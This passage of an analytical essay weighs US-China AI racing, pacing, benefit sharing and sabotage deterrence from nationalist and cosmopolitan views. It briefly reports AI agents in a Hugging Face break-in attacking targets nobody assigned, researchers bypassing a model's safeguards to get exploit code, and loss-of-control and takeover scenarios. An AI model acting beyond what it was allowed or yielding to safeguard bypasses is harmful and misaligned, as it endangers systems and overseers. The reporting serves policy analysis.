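| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never enough |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Both papers use these numbers to rank the outcomes, so the percentages are only illustrative. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, racing is still at least as good as holding back after they account for its dangers and the doubts about winning. Holding back becomes better only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation, so this step matters most. A sceptic can accept the earlier steps but argue that the United States and China won't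 cooperate well enough to get those benefits.

Their argument may be stronger than their table, however. They lower the payoff for the risk of catastrophe when both countries race, but not when only one does, even though a lone racer can also lose control. If that risk lowered the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, holding back would be better if the rival was more likely than not to hold back too, even without the benefits of cooperation.

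Katzke and Futerman conclude from their lower threshold that inspections don't have to be perfect. If restraint makes sense at 11 percent confidence, each side can accept a fair amount of doubt about the other. But neither paper has an answer for someone who is sure that China will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it unrealistic, though many American hawks seem to think it is the one they face.

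### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

A middle position is to get ahead and then use the lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment.

In 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still wants them to stay ahead but argues that companies must now improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. The other is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

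Pacing, as he calls it, doesn't mean stopping. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check its safety work. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

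Amodei also answers the claim that safety research depends on faster progress. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. He has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and a coordinated slowdown would stop competitors from overtaking it. But outsiders can check much of his evidence, including the Hugging Face attack.

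It is doubtful that the United States is far enough ahead to delay for a year or two. The next table uses the midpoints of ChinaTalk's estimates, 6.5 and 13.5 months, to show which country would reach a given level of AI first if the United States delayed it and China didn't.

| | US delays by 6 months | US delays by 12 months | US delays by 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps its current speed | US first by half a month | China first by 5.5 months | China first by 17.5 months |
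| China loses all it gains from following | US first by 7.5 months | US first by 1.5 months | China first by 10.5 months |

The truth is probably between the rows, since slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, but they would keep what they have already learned. A six-month delay looks tolerable. A one-year delay would be risky, and a two-year delay would require China's agreement or a much bigger slowdown in China than ChinaTalk's figures imply.

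ChinaTalk is fairly optimistic about a slowdown. If companies kept building at full speed but held new models back for testing, China would have fewer models to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink. Limiting the companies' computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Parrack thinks the lead in months matters less than the nine-to-one advantage in computing power, which becomes more valuable as AI takes over research. On that view, the United States could slow down and still outpace China later.

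That advantage could shrink. If the largest American company had a fifth of US AI computing power and China pooled all of its own, the company would have less than twice as much as China. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed.

Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would move China towards the second row of the table, but they also make his third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But critics in the West have called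 it a gift to China, as Leavy (2026) does in the title of an UnHerd article.

A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, because the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. Even a more cautious government might hold back most of its lead, because it couldn't be sure how close China was. If it had a seven-month lead and held back four months, it could delay by only three, a quarter of the shortest delay Amodei has in mind.

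### What the facts would not settle

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Tests might show whether companies can control more advanced systems, and intelligence agencies might find a Chinese crash programme or establish that there isn't one. It is harder to find out in advance whether China would hold back if the United States did, because Beijing's choice depends on what it expects Washington to do.

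Two American nationalists who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how bad defeat would be. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, on the possibility that testing it would destroy the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance". Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War slogan that ranks the outcomes the other way, "Better dead than Red". Evidence about how China would treat a defeated country might bring the two sides closer, but it couldn't settle how much self-government is worth compared with survival.

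They might also disagree about which compatriots count. For someone who includes Americans not yet born, extinction would be a greater loss, but so would a permanent dictatorship. They would also still disagree about relative gains.

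## Who should receive the gains from advanced AI?

A cosmopolitan wants the gains from advanced AI to go wherever they do the most good, while a nationalist wants compatriots to have them first. The two views differ more on this question than on safety. Extinction would kill compatriots and foreigners alike, but each dollar of AI profit can go to only one person, and most of the people who need it badly live outside the countries that will earn it.

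### What an extra dollar does

Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. An extra dollar then does 40 times as much good for someone on $2,000 a year as for someone on $80,000.

Suppose the richer person's government has a dollar to spare. The dollar does 1 ÷ 80,000 of good at home and w ÷ 2,000 abroad, where w is the weight the government gives to good done abroad. The government keeps the dollar only if w is below 1/40. If half of every dollar sent abroad were lost on the way, it would keep the dollar if w were below 1/20.

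Even a modest weight on foreigners' welfare implies a lot of giving. If there were one poor foreigner for every compatriot, a government with w = 0.1 would give away about $5,500 per compatriot each year, or 7 percent of income. The United Nations asks rich countries for a tenth of that, 0.7 percent of national income. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that target in 2023. Most of these governments either give foreigners very little weight where money is concerned or doubt that aid works.

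The figure of 40 depends on the logarithm. If the good done by a dollar fell with the square root of income instead, the ratio would be about 6, and the government would keep the dollar at any w below 0.16.

AI could lower the threshold. If it doubled incomes in the rich country to $160,000 and left those in the poor one unchanged, the government would keep the dollar only if w were below 1/80. A government could therefore gain a reason to share without caring any more about foreigners.

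### A claim to benefit

Some cosmopolitans think everyone is entitled to a share of the gains, not just that sharing would do good. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that advanced technologies "belong to the world", meaning that every person is owed some material benefit from them. Their five arguments appeal to human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge that inventors draw on, and injustice in the world economy.

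Two earlier inventions illustrate the choice between keeping a technology's benefits and sharing them. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save women and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than a century to protect the family business. In 1959 Volvo let every other carmaker use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Most nationalists, like cosmopolitans, would presumably prefer Volvo's choice. But Volvo only had to share a design, because other carmakers paid to make their own belts. If an AI model is shared, someone has to keep paying for the chips and electricity that run it.

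A nationalist can accept part of the human rights argument, because it requires much less than giving everyone's interests equal weight. Under this argument, people have a claim to a technology if it is the best feasible way to feed them or keep them alive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that this claim weakens as people's needs are met and ends once they have enough. Such a claim would support AI for rural clinics but not a worldwide dividend.

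The argument from shared knowledge supports sharing the gains more widely, since people in many countries contributed to the science behind AI. A nationalist could answer that the science was open to every country, but only a few paid to turn it into working systems. That seems a fair reason for those few to keep more than an equal share, but not everything.

### Who gains if nobody shares?

Without redistribution, the gains will probably go to a small group such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). A nationalist should dislike this too, since few of their compatriots belong to that group.

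But a government can tax only what is within its jurisdiction. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, points out that the advanced chips and nearly all the leading AI companies are in a few rich countries. Those countries can decide how heavily to tax the chips and companies, while the rest have to rent chips from abroad. A tax on use could give poorer countries some revenue from the AI their own people use.

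AI could leave some poor countries worse off. Many compete by offering cheap labour, and Dennis and colleagues warn that AI could erode this advantage. If software takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, the Philippines loses wages and the software's owner gains profits.

Trade will spread some of the benefits anyway. In early 2025 people in most countries could use the leading chatbots, and anyone with the right equipment could download free models that were nearly as good. Cost was a bigger obstacle. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would take at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite newer figures, from 2025, showing that one in ten people live on less than $3 a day. They also cite a figure of two billion people without internet access, whom a cheaper chatbot would not help.

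### Who would pay?

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) made an early proposal that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous future profits. The donation would work like an income tax, except that the brackets would grow with the world economy.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
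| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Smaller profits would yield very little. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $1.2 trillion a year would owe $10.8 billion, or about $15 for each of the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

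A promise to share windfall profits from AI costs a company least when those profits look unlikely. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. (Their stated discount rate seems to give a figure closer to $1 billion.) At a 20 percent chance, the expected cost would be 20 times as high, so companies have less reason to sign as the profits become more likely.

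OpenAI started with a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and gave the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain that is required by its structure to give away profits above some level.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They favour the clause partly because it needs only a company's consent, not a political majority's, and partly because the money can cross borders. A nationalist government would probably prefer the tax because the clause allows money to leave the country.

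Money isn't the only thing that countries could share. The next table condenses the options that Dennis and colleagues discuss.

| What recipients get | Who could pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, data and training | Governments, international bodies, AI companies | More developers may be able to build dangerous systems |
| Use of finished models | Companies, by charging less in poor countries, or governments, through subsidies | Criminals get access too, and the provider can withdraw it |
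| Money | Companies, taxpayers or an international fund | Donors may break their promises, and recipient governments may waste the money |

An international fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, so it would have the most money to distribute when AI was disrupting the most jobs.

### A stake in a joint project

Countries could also build advanced AI together and share the results. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests one big project might be easier to keep safe and secure than many competing ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI for people the market serves badly.

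The leading country has the least obvious reason to join a shared AI project. Suppose it would win a race 70 percent of the time, with victory worth 1 and defeat 0.2. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.76 to it. Now suppose two countries own a joint project equally, and half the gains are worth 0.8 to each, because the second half of the gains adds less value than the first. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the joint project is also worth 0.76. The leader should therefore join if racing carries any risk of catastrophe.

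If the leader valued half the gains at only 0.6, as a government that cares a lot about being in charge might, it should join only if it put the risk from racing above 25 percent. The calculation also assumes that the leader's partner won't take what it learns and leave.

### What does a country get for sharing?

From a national-interest view (w = 0), sharing is justified only if the giver's own people gain more than they lose. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways this could happen.

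A government can subsidise exports to win markets. Foreign schools, hospitals and ministries that build their systems around American AI will probably keep paying for it, and will have less reason to buy Chinese AI. By 2023, the US export credit bank had provided very little such support, approving nearly $8 million of financing for AI purchases in almost four years.

Sharing the gains can also persuade countries to cooperate on safety. Dennis and colleagues compare this with "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme that certifies countries as safe only if they restrict trade in AI products with non-members. Sharing would encourage countries that are not at the forefront of AI to join.

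Persuading other countries to accept rules that reduce AI risk could justify sharing large sums. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, cutting the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. If $100 billion of shared benefits persuaded other countries to accept rules that cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, that reduction would be worth about $129 billion to Americans. But the payments would go to countries that could build dangerous AI, make the chips or host the data centres.

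The last reason is that sharing makes losing less frightening. In the earlier two-country example, each government has an even chance of winning if both race or both hold back, and a lone racer wins 70 percent of the time. If either races, the risk of catastrophe rises from 5 to 15 percent. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0.2, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Suppose both governments now promise that the winner will give the loser a quarter of the value of victory, leaving the winner with 0.75 and the loser with 0.45. If both hold back, each still expects 0.57, but a government that races alone now expects 0.56, down from 0.65. Each therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, even if neither cares about foreigners. Promising only a fifth would not quite be enough.

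The kind of benefit the winner of an AI race promises to share matters as much as the amount. Money or medicine makes losing more bearable without improving a country's chances of winning. Chips and model designs also improve those chances, and Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can draw a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

A promise to share the gains also has to be believable. A country with a decisive advantage could break its word and nobody could punish it, so the promise is least reliable in the outcome other countries fear most. Giving those countries shares in the leading AI companies before the race is decided might help a little, though a government could still seize them.

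### Countries with nothing to sell

These reasons for sharing the gains justify little sharing with a poor country that has no AI laboratory, no chip factory and few paying customers. Suppose a country has 20 million people with an average income of $1,000. If they spent 1 percent of their income on American AI and a fifth of that was profit, American companies would earn $40 million a year. A US government that cared only about that profit would pay at most $40 million a year to keep it, or $2 per person in the poor country. But a dollar does 80 times as much good there as it does for an American earning $80,000, so anyone who gives a foreigner's welfare more than 1/80 the weight of an American's has reason to give more.

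Countries often agree to share benefits in return for something. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes in simplified terms as payment for genetic resources. A country with rare plants has something to offer drug companies, but a country with no part in the AI supply chain has much less to offer AI companies. One argument for sharing with such countries anyway is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should get some of the benefits. But this is an argument from fairness, and a government that cares only about its own citizens can ignore it if the people making it can't help or hurt those citizens.

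Rivalry between the United States and China may give such countries some leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that this rivalry already influences how the benefits of AI spread. A government with a vote at the United Nations, a port or a mineral deposit can ask each side for a better offer. But the best offers would go to the most useful allies, which may not be the poorest countries, and the offers might shrink if the rivalry ended.

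A leading country could also use its control of AI to coerce others. Dennis and colleagues describe how it could restrict a technology that trade would have spread anyway, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could let another country's hospitals come to depend on its models, then threaten to cut off access. A poor country that accepts help today could have less freedom to refuse demands later.

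### American and Chinese offers

Since 2025, American policy has mostly been to sell AI abroad. In July of that year President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. A government concerned only with its own country could have the same aims. Buyers benefit too, as in any voluntary trade, but the programme gives nobody a reason to serve people who can't pay.

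China presents its offers as help with development. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it made "shared benefits" a basic principle and promised poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI products. In 2024 it introduced a resolution on building AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted. It has since published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

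China's wording is more cosmopolitan, but this is weak evidence of a higher w, because promises of infrastructure can also win customers for Chinese companies and support for China's ideas about how to govern AI. Dennis and colleagues treat the initiative as evidence that leading countries see the strategic value of sharing, and they say the same of a 2024 American partnership that pledged $100 million to help developing countries with AI. Stronger evidence of a higher w would be either country giving generously to places whose votes and markets it didn't need.

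The United Nations has looked for ways to fund AI capacity-building that don't depend on rivalry between countries. The World Internet Conference reports that the Secretary-General has submitted a paper on financing options. All of the options are voluntary, so countries could benefit without contributing.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it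 switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

For years, American export controls had dealt with the chips and tools behind AI. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note on Mondaq, describes what it calls the first known use of such controls on a particular advanced model.

The government cited national security as its reason for the order. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defending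 the order in nationalist terms: "America First. Always".

So the order doesn't show that US officials wanted to keep the economic gains from AI at home. If the worry was hacking, though, nationality was a crude test, because it would have stopped a Canadian engineer at Anthropic but not an American criminal. Officials may have used it more because export control law gives the government power over what foreigners receive than because they give less weight to foreigners.

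The way access returned is better evidence of priorities. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), there were about 100 of them, and they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so a country that wanted it to protect its own hospitals and power stations had to wait for Washington's decision.

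Some countries were in a better position to ask. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and some Indian agencies and companies had recently gained access to Mythos, according to unnamed sources in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Britain has money to build alternatives. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to the Estonian site AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Few poor countries have such a large market or so much money to invest in AI.

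The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it probably hurt the American export programme. A ministry choosing between an American service and a slightly weaker model that it can download now has to consider that Washington might cut off the service overnight. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, which makes it safer for the recipient but more dangerous for everyone else, since it could turn out to help people build weapons.

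## What may a leading country do to the people of a rival country?

Many nationalists think a government may decline to help foreigners, for example by keeping its best AI to itself, but may rarely harm them, for example by wrecking a foreign data centre. Miller's "morally bounded" nationalism makes much the same distinction, and he also holds that people everywhere have basic human rights.

### Helping and harming

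The weight w can't express this distinction. It treats a foreigner who dies for want of help and a foreigner whom the government kills as equal losses. A second weight can separate them. Let h be how much a harm that the government inflicts on a foreigner counts against an equal benefit to a compatriot. Then:

value = net benefit to compatriots + w × help to foreigners − h × harm done to foreigners

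Suppose a government has enough medicine to save either 100 compatriots or 1,000 foreigners. It is also considering sabotage that would save 100 compatriots but kill 60 foreign bystanders.

| Government | w | h | Sends the medicine abroad? | Carries out the sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely national | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Bounded nationalist | 0.05 | 5 | No | No |
| Cosmopolitan who only adds up lives | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
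| Cosmopolitan with a duty not to harm | 1 | 5 | Yes | No |

A cosmopolitan who only adds up lives is far more generous to foreigners than the bounded nationalist, but also more willing to kill foreign bystanders. (They would also kill 60 compatriots to save 100 foreigners.) A government's w is therefore a poor guide to what it would do to people abroad.

A government that considers only its own people's interests recognizes no duty to avoid harming foreigners. It spares them only when hurting them would bring retaliation, lost trade or some other harm to its own people. This protects the people of a strong rival fairly well, but it would stop protecting them once the leading country had a decisive advantage and their government could no longer retaliate.

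Most people who accept a duty not to harm others make an exception for self-defence if the threat is real, nothing milder would stop it, and the harm is proportionate to the threat. Much of the disagreement about rival countries is over whether these conditions hold.

### Refusing to sell chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for chip export controls on grounds of national interest. They expect advanced chips to become the basis of economic power, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers. They report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

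They would treat chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer. Each chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and disable itself if smugglers moved it to a forbidden country. Their main targets are terrorists and small rogue states, though their example of a smuggling route ends in China.

The controls cause a small loss to each of many people in China. A hospital might wait longer for better diagnostic software, or a small company might pay more for computing time. Suppose the controls cost each of China's 1.4 billion people $10 a year, or $14 billion in total, and give Americans extra security worth $5 billion. If refusing to sell is only a failure to help, the bounded nationalist in the table counts the Chinese loss as $0.7 billion and keeps the controls, but if refusing to sell is a harm, they count the loss as $70 billion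 and drop the controls.

When a country declines to sell its own products, that usually looks like a failure to help, but preventing others from selling theirs is closer to harm. The United States has also done the latter, by restricting what foreign makers of chips and chipmaking tools may send to China. A cosmopolitan who thinks advanced technology belongs to the world would call any refusal to sell it a harm, since it keeps people from something they are owed.

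Both views can support keeping chips from terrorists, who might attack either country. Both might also support selling chips for civilian use if the seller could check where the chips went. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

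Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors also expect states to threaten each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower held back its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate with its own.

They argue that a country that makes a bid for superintelligence will either lose control of the system, which puts every other country in danger, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Either way, the other countries have a reason to disable the project before it is finished.

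They also have the means. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. Spies and hackers could get into either kind. A government that understands this will expect to lose its project, so it won't make the bid. If MAIM works, no country attacks another and superintelligence arrives later.

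The first two columns of the table follow Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation. The third is a judgement about who would suffer at each step.

| Step | Example | Who is hurt in the rival country |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal messages | Hardly anyone |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run or making chips fail | The company's owners and staff |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | Anyone who relies on the same electricity or online services |
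| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre | Workers and people living nearby |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Potentially anyone |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Governments would agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary online services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, following the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

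At w = 0 and h = 0, sabotage makes sense whenever it protects compatriots more than retaliation would harm them. Cosmopolitans object that it hurts people who had no say in their government's AI programme. But the reason for the sabotage matters, because stopping a system that nobody could control also protects the people of the country it hits, while sabotage that only keeps the attacker ahead doesn't benefit them.

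Both views could therefore support an attack to stop an uncontrollable system, as long as it didn't start a war. If the attack removed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, it would save 8 million lives worldwide in expectation. But if it also had a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill 10 million people in expectation and do more harm than good.

In an essay, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that the aggressor is the country that seeks total dominance.

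This answer is good only if the rival really is making such a bid, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish that from an effort to build better office software. It also gives China the same right against American laboratories. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article that accompanied the strategy, asks readers to imagine Beijing in the lead and consider how Washington might reasonably respond. Anyone who would approve of American sabotage in that case can hardly call Chinese sabotage of an American bid unprovoked.

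### Would the threats keep the peace?

The RAND researchers also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. A government that loses its project to sabotage gets no superintelligence, but neither does one that gives up its project, and carrying on at least offers a chance of success.

Suppose a stalemate is worth 0.6 to a government and dominance is worth 1, leaving aside the danger of losing control. If a bid for dominance has a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage, the government will make it unless it would lose at least about 7 percent of what it has now by failing. If the chance is 50 percent, the loss needed to deter it rises to two thirds. MAIM can therefore work with mild penalties only if sabotage is very reliable.

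Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats help even against a determined rival. The rival has to spend money on protection, and may choose less dangerous methods if other countries direct their strongest threats at the more dangerous ones. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger action. That would make a bid riskier, but only because the countries had moved closer to war.

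Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on weak computer security and fragile supply chains, which a state could exploit without missiles. If cyberattacks failed, only missiles would be left, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident that cyberattacks would work. They point out that even countries at war have carried out few that had a large effect.

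Governments would also have to know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the scheme assumes outsiders can detect when progress reaches a certain level and interrupt it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may attack by mistake.

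Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also propose a red line, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They cite projections that recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to step in. They argue that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. For example, the United States has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

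The power grid is only a partial comparison, because everyone notices a blackout. Amodei says AI already helps speed up its own development, but no visible event marks the day when this help becomes fully autonomous research.

Even a successful standoff would be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to make huge data centres unnecessary at some point, which would leave no obvious targets for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use the time to set up inspections and, eventually, joint off-switches.

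Mazarr recommends almost the opposite. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one country total control. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

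Mazarr's plan threatens the rival's people much less. But hardening data centres reassures a rival only if it mainly fears an attack on its own. If it fears what is being built in the other country's data centres, hardening those will frighten it more.

### Coercion from a position of superiority

In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that criticises the proposal, reports that RAND and Amodei both call it the "entente". The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian countries. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, it would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and would offer a share in the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote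 democracy. It would also use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies.

The nationalist argument for the plan is that a rival without allies or chips can do less harm. Some cosmopolitans may also like it, since its benefits would spread beyond the coalition. But it would hurt citizens of countries that refuse the bargain. A Chinese cancer patient might wait years for an AI-designed drug because the Chinese government refused to sign, a decision the patient had no vote on.

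Supplying the drug on conditions is a real offer if it would never have reached China otherwise, because China gains an extra choice. If ordinary trade would have brought the drug there, withholding it until Beijing gives way is closer to a threat. Military pressure is a threat in either case.

*The Hopium Wars* argues that the strategy is against American security interests whatever one's ethics, because if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". This objection holds even at w = 0. The American magazine *Current Affairs* objects on moral grounds. It calls the division into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and says the plan would give enormous power to an American president who had just invaded another country.

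In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield such power. That presumably includes the systems of democracies.

The two views can agree more easily on narrower conditions. If the coalition asked only for inspections of dangerous AI projects, the Chinese public would gain protection as well as medicine. It is much less clear that people abroad would welcome a demand for a change of government.

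### Is defeat ever good for the losers?

Some cosmopolitans want one side to win because they think the other side's people would be better off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a version of this argument, though they don't endorse racing. On this version, liberal democracies may be less likely to abuse a decisive advantage, and might either leave other countries mostly alone or spread liberal democracy.

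Believing that victory would liberate the rival's people can make a cosmopolitan quite hawkish. The earlier cosmopolitan thought that the rival's people would get 0.4 if their own rulers won and 0.2 if their rulers lost. If they would instead get 0.7 after their rulers lost, because the winner would share medicine and end their government's surveillance, the value to the world of the leading country losing would fall from 0.5 to 0.35. This cosmopolitan would then accept a total risk of catastrophe of about 36 percent to win, instead of 27 percent.

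The argument needs evidence of what the winner would do, and the rival country's people may disagree with it. Many people who dislike their own government would still resent a foreign one, even if it made them richer. If most Chinese people, when free to answer, said they preferred their present rulers to American control, a cosmopolitan could hardly ignore them. A Chinese cosmopolitan could also point to American poverty or gun deaths to make the same argument for Chinese control of the United States.

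Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seemed to think the United States could frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They call this "a tall order". Many of those killed in such a war would be the people it was meant to free.

### Permanent dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that defeats even nuclear deterrence and subjects every rival to one state's will. They warn that this monopoly might last indefinitely, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

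The national argument for permanent dominance is that the dominant country would never have to fear attack again. But the people of the rival country, and their grandchildren, would lose the power to govern themselves. They would have no way to correct the dominant country if it started out kind and became cruel. Self-defence doesn't justify permanent dominance, because it would continue long after the threat had gone.

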